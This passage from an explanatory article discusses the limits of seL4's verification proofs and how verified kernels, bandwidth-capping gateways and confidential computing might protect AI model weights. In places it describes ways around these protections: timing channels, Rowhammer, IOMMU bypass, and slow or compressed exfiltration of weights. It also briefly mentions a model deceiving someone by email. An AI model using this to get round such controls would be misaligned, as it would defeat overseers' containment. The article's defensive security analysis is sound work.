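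Devices are a bigger gap. A network card can usually write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that this never happens. System builders can verify the card's driver or restrict the card with an IOMMU, although none of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU itself. In 2026, the company Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system, using simplified stand-ins for the calls to seL4. UNSW Sydney is developing Pancake, a programming language that makes drivers easier to verify, and is using it to rewrite C components.

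The proofs cover only seL4 running on a single processor core. A multicore version exists, in which all cores share one kernel and take turns using it, but it is unverified. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a bug that let programs crash the multicore version on some Arm systems. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney found that the lock that enforces the turns can make critical operations take around 50% longer. Zhu's alternative is a *multikernel*, which runs an independent copy of seL4 on each core and needs no such lock. A German government agency is funding the verification of a multikernel version, and in March 2026 Heiser said the work was in progress. Riverside Research, an American non-profit, has built a prototype of a third design, in which one core runs the kernel on behalf of all the others.

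*Timing channels* are the main gap in the confidentiality proof. Two programs that take turns on a core also share its cache. If the key program's memory accesses depend on the key, then so does which of the camera program's data stays in the cache. The camera program can then learn something about the key by timing its own memory accesses, even though the key program never sent it anything.

seL4's developers are working on a remedy called *time protection*. The kernel divides shared hardware such as caches between groups of programs, or resets it when switching from one group to the next, so that one group's activity cannot affect another's timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) presents it as a counterpart to the memory protection that operating systems already provide. Work on proving time protection used to break many of seL4's existing proofs.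 According to Sison's abstract for the September 2026 summit, a new approach has removed the main cause of this breakage. Sison's group has also built communication channels, on a RISC-V design called Cheshire, that let information flow one way without a timing leak in the other direction. It has not yet verified these channels or finished the wider proof of time protection.

Finally, the proofs assume that the processor follows its specification. Arm and RISC-V now have formal specifications of their instruction sets, and seL4's binary verification uses them, but nobody can guarantee that a given chip conforms. Miller and his Foresight co-authors worry about backdoors added at the factory, and they judge credibly correct hardware too expensive. A buyer can recompile seL4 and recheck its proofs on a different computer, but has no comparable way to check a finished chip. Inspecting all of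 a chip's circuits generally destroys it, and finding no problem in one chip is only weak evidence that others are sound.

### Attacks on what nobody specified

In a note from about April 2026, the Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues, as a general objection, that attackers will work through whatever the specification left out. Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the note because it can chain vulnerabilities on its own.

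The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that seL4 version 17.0.0 followed an audit of kernel code outside the scope of the proofs. The release contains security-relevant changes, and the foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

The usual reply is that a small verified core still confines everything else. On the helicopter, the attackers gained little from controlling an entire Linux system. A small core also gives attackers less code to search for flaws. In a verified configuration of seL4, about 1,500 lines of boot and assembly code fall outside the proof, while a mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines. Defenders can also review 1,500 lines themselves. But this count excludes the hardware, the firmware, the configuration and any driver whose device can write to memory, which together are far larger than the kernel.

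The reply is stronger for integrity than for secrecy. A timing channel lets a confined program learn things but does not by itself let it change anything. Only the confidentiality proof relies on the assumption about hidden channels. Someone who wants to keep a helicopter under control can therefore rely on seL4 more than someone who wants to keep a file secret from another program on the same processor.

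A superintelligent attacker would be the hardest case. In September 2025 Miller discussed the risks of superintelligence for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Peterson as moderator. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning anyone from building a superintelligence, while Miller argues that such a pause would make a single dominant superintelligence more likely, which he sees as the greatest danger. The Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* lists seL4 and a hardware fault called Rowhammer among the topics they covered.

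The seL4 proofs assume that memory changes only when something writes to it, and Rowhammer violates that assumption. In vulnerable memory chips, a program that repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, including rows it has no permission to change. If that happens, in Heiser's words, "all bets are off." The theorem about seL4 is still true, but the real machine no longer matches the one it describes. Rowhammer became widely known in 2014, five years after the first seL4 proof. Greater intelligence would not help an attacker find an exception to a valid theorem, but it might well help them find the next physical effect that the hardware model leaves out, and nobody can list those effects in advance.

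## Could such systems protect AI models and their weights today?

A verified kernel could protect some of the places that hold a model's weights, but not the graphics processors that do most of the computation.

### The path of the weights

Suppose a company starts a chatbot on a cluster of servers. A storage server holds the weights, usually encrypted. Each computing server reads its share into main memory, decrypts it and copies it to its graphics processors. A large model doesn't fit on one graphics processor, so many processors each hold a part and constantly exchange intermediate results. During training, the cluster also regularly saves snapshots of the weights to storage.

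| Place | What a verified kernel could do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage server | Confine the program that holds the decryption keys | Misuse by people with a right to the keys |
| Main memory | Separate the program that loads the weights from all others | The loading program, and devices that read memory directly |
| Graphics processors | Decide which program may use each one | The driver and the firmware |
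| Internal network | Decide which program may use each network card | The card's firmware, and direct transfers between devices |
| Link to the outside | Limit how much data leaves | Theft slow enough to stay within the limit |

The graphics processor is the hardest part to protect. seL4 could run its driver as an ordinary program, so that a flaw in the driver would not endanger the kernel. But the driver moves the weights, so anyone who took it over could probably copy them. The manufacturer supplies the processor's firmware, which controls a chip that can only calculate with unencrypted weights. The driver and the firmware therefore stay in the trusted computing base, whichever kernel the server runs.

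Graphics processors, like network cards, can read and write main memory directly. An IOMMU is hardware that checks each memory request from a device against a table of the memory that device may use. If faulty firmware on a graphics processor tries to read a cryptographic key outside its permitted buffer, the IOMMU blocks the request.

This protects the rest of the server from the device, but it can't protect the weights, which the device already has. Operators often let network cards fetch data straight from graphics processors to save time, and on some server configurations these transfers bypass the IOMMU. The protection also depends on the software that fills in the table, and on seL4 that software is unverified. The seL4 Foundation's programme for its September 2026 summit lists a clean model for IOMMU support as work in progress at UNSW Sydney.

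### Limiting what can leave

The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. In the 2024 talk that the Foresight Institute summarised, Keri Warr of Anthropic pointed out that large models take up terabytes and that a small part of a snapshot is of little use to a thief. Warr proposed sending all of a cluster's traffic through a proxy that limits the transfer rate.

At 1 gigabit per second, one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to transfer. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes about 116 days, which gives defenders much longer to notice. These rates are illustrative and are not Warr's. A thief could cut the 116 days to 29 by first compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

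A low cap on outgoing data suits a training cluster, which has little reason to send much out. It is harder to apply to a cluster that serves customers. If 10,000 people each receive 50 word fragments a second, at about four bytes per fragment, the cluster has to send 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could extract a terabyte in under six days, although using the whole allowance would cut off the customers and so attract attention.

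Anthropic later adopted this kind of control. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the company's protections for model weights, along with a rule that two people must authorise access.

A limit on outbound data is only as reliable as the machine that enforces it, and that machine could run seL4. For example, the cluster's only outside connection could pass through a small gateway with two network cards, each with its own driver program, and a third program between the drivers that counts bytes. The inner driver, on the cluster side, would hold a capability to pass data to the counter but none to reach the outer driver. An IOMMU would restrict each card's memory access to its own buffers. The counter would forward up to 100 kilobytes each second and make the rest wait. An attacker who controlled every server in the cluster and the inner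 driver still could not exceed that limit.

seL4 suits this job better than most. The gateway needs no graphics processor, and a single processor core could handle the traffic, so the lack of a verified multicore kernel would not matter. What it mainly needs is integrity, since an attacker must not be able to change the counter or get around it. The timing channels that weaken seL4's confidentiality proof are a minor concern here because the gateway keeps few secrets.

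Some of the parts exist. LionsOS, an operating system that UNSW Sydney is building on seL4, can already run a firewall. Alain Kägi of Lewis & Clark College has verified a C implementation of UDP, a basic internet protocol. Somebody would still have to verify the counter, both drivers and the IOMMU set-up.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for almost the same guarantee. They want verified network infrastructure that stops a machine, a program or an AI agent from uploading more than a specified amount. They add that such guarantees are easier to achieve for companies running AI agents internally, because these companies can inspect their traffic more freely than a cloud provider can inspect its customers' traffic.

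The gateway would control only the traffic on the cable it sits on. It would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and a forgotten maintenance link would bypass it.

### seL4 on servers in 2026

Running the computing servers themselves on seL4 is much further off. In an abstract for the same summit, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney calls seL4's use in large server environments "underexplored". Most seL4 systems have a largely fixed set of programs, whereas data centres constantly start and stop programs and move them between machines. Zhu's prototype, Carrels, puts each program in an isolated container that operators can create, remove or move while the system runs. Zhu reports low overhead in preliminary tests.

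Even starting seL4 on a standard server is awkward. The firmware on modern x86 servers hands over the processor in 64-bit mode, but seL4's boot code expects an older mode. On Arm, developers fix the memory layout when they build the kernel, but a server's layout is known only at start-up. Daniel Schwyn's proposal to move such decisions out of the kernel's boot code would address both problems.

The need to run existing software is less of an obstacle than it was. Bill Nguyen of UNSW Sydney has described a version of LionsOS that runs modern Windows and desktop Linux in virtual machines on x86. A laboratory could in principle keep its Linux-based AI software and run a few trusted programs beside it, as Boeing's engineers did on the helicopter. But seL4's correctness proof does not cover the virtualisation features of x86 processors. And if the Linux virtual machine holds both the weights and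 the graphics processors, an attacker who breaks into it can reach both without escaping the virtual machine.

No AI laboratory, cloud company or chip maker is publicly known to use seL4 to protect the weights of a large model. The nearest thing is a verified component that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for its hypervisor, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one server. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the component as a small part of the hypervisor. The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through this component. AWS wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and proved that it keeps each virtual machine's data private and unaltered. The company's mailing-list announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that seL4's developers also use.

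The proofs cover the core operations of starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor were the first in a major public cloud to have verified isolation in production. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and AWS has announced nothing similar for its servers with graphics processors. Still, AWS has shown that a large cloud company will pay for verified isolation. AWS replaced the most sensitive part of its existing hypervisor, a far smaller change than Miller and his co-authors propose.

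### Confidential computing and RAND's levels

Cloud companies and chip makers have put more effort into *confidential computing*, which protects a program from the machine's operators. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot read. It also signs a record of the software it loaded, a step called *remote attestation*. The owner of the weights can check this record and release the key that decrypts them only if the software is the expected version. Nvidia offers a similar mode on recent graphics processors.

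This takes the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff out of the trusted computing base for secrecy. That base still includes the chip, its firmware, the manufacturer's signing keys and all the software inside the protected virtual machine, which usually includes Linux. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that Linux system can read the weights despite the encryption.

seL4 could replace Linux there. Alexander Weidinger of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has got seL4 to start inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. Weidinger's team also replaced the usual start-up software with a minimal loader, and in 2026 it was adding remote attestation. To protect a working model this way, somebody would also have to get the graphics processor's driver running on seL4 or give it a separate virtual machine, and that driver would again be able to read the weights.

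Much of this discussion uses the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level is defined by the attackers it should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, give a timeline of more than five years for reaching level 5. Much of the work required concerns people, because a single insider could take the weights in minutes, and no kernel can distinguish a bribed engineer with valid access from an honest one.

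Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth, and formal verification came ninth. Third place went to permission systems for AI agents. Here the paper recommends giving an agent only what its task requires instead of all its user's permissions, which is least authority under another name. (One of the authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, as the paper discloses.)

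So the field's agenda includes verified components and the main idea behind capabilities. Formal verification was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, but the experts gave their scores before October 2026, when the evidence on cost changed.

### Cheaper proofs

That month, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem announced that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from the tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. Each test calls a library at a particular entry point. The researchers turned tests into theorems about every possible input up to a certain size, and Claude proved them.

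EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each entry point, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The theorems apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux, and they do not require a library to return correct answers.

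The whole project took a few weeks. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs. The seL4 proofs have well over a million lines. The Russian news site OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

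Nobody needs to read 180 million lines to trust the result. Kleppmann (2025) argued a year earlier in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Leip believes it is the first of its kind to be published. The team used AI models guided by human experts.

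Making proofs easier to produce could help seL4's developers with unfinished work such as drivers, boot code and the multicore version. It also makes it easier for everybody else to stay on Linux, because a company can now get proofs for libraries it already uses. But those libraries still run with all their user's permissions, and their proofs assume that Linux behaves as modeled. That assumption is the weak point, given how many flaws AI has found in the Linux kernel, and a verified kernel would make it more reliable.

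The remaining difficulty is deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the gateway and the graphics driver support their claim. The gateway's main requirement can be stated in one sentence: no more than 100 kilobytes may leave in any second. A specification for the driver would have to describe how the graphics processor responds to every command, and much of that information is proprietary to the manufacturer.

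### Reasons to switch

Keeping existing software is also becoming riskier. Anthropic's researchers write that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, and that the standard defences against cyberattacks no longer suffice. This strengthens the case for replacing existing software. But the same project also used Claude to patch the bugs it found, and easier patching helps old software stay in use.

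Regulation may reward verification more directly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products and applies in full from December 2027. If a manufacturer follows the official standard for its type of product, the authorities presume that the product complies. June Andronick, of Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, submitted three additions on formal verification to the standard for operating systems, covering functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters have accepted all three. Without them, the maker of a verified system would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as scans of the code for memory errors. The standard is not yet final, and it concerns products on the EU market, so it would put little pressure on a laboratory that builds software for its own cluster.

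Governments have so far been more willing than AI companies to use seL4. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began studying it in 2016 and has since worked on several products based on it. In the United States, the engineering company DornerWorks is adapting a satellite platform so that operators can first run all their old software in one virtual machine on seL4 and then move the programs out one at a time. The satellite keeps working at every stage of this small-scale version of the genetic takeover.

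The summit's certification panel discussed a deadlock that may explain why such cases remain rare. Regulators won't require verification until the tools are mature, investors won't fund that development without a market, and buyers are waiting for the regulators. A few AI companies with weights worth billions of dollars could break the deadlock by ordering something as small as the gateway.

### Proofs about computers and proofs about models

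Even if a laboratory did all of this and no attacker could steal its weights, the model could still give a customer dangerous advice or use its access to a company's email to deceive someone. The kernel's proofs cover which program can reach which data, not what a neural network has learned to do.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want proofs to cover much more. They argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AI, and their examples include DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic model of a human body or a society. Engineers verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but they proved only that the software was free of certain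 internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. Software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, according to an analysis that Dickson cites.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Remote attestation partly solves this for software, but it relies on a chip that the buyer cannot fully inspect.

A commenter replying to Dickson on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that he is attacking a more extreme proposal than the one actually made. The commenter cites narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Omohundro has likewise said that his focus is protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, and that engineers should design systems from the start so that they can prove them safe. The two sides are close on that narrower goal, because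 Dickson agrees that verifying code is worthwhile, especially where AI will run power plants and water systems. His objection is much stronger against proofs about pathogens or misinformation, which would require first defining harm and then modeling the people it affects.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favours using AI to build verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks building only such tools, and not generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

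In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes extracting the learned algorithm from the network and verifying that instead. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically converted the algorithm it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Such a proof requires an exact definition of correct behavior, which exists for addition but which nobody has written for giving good advice.
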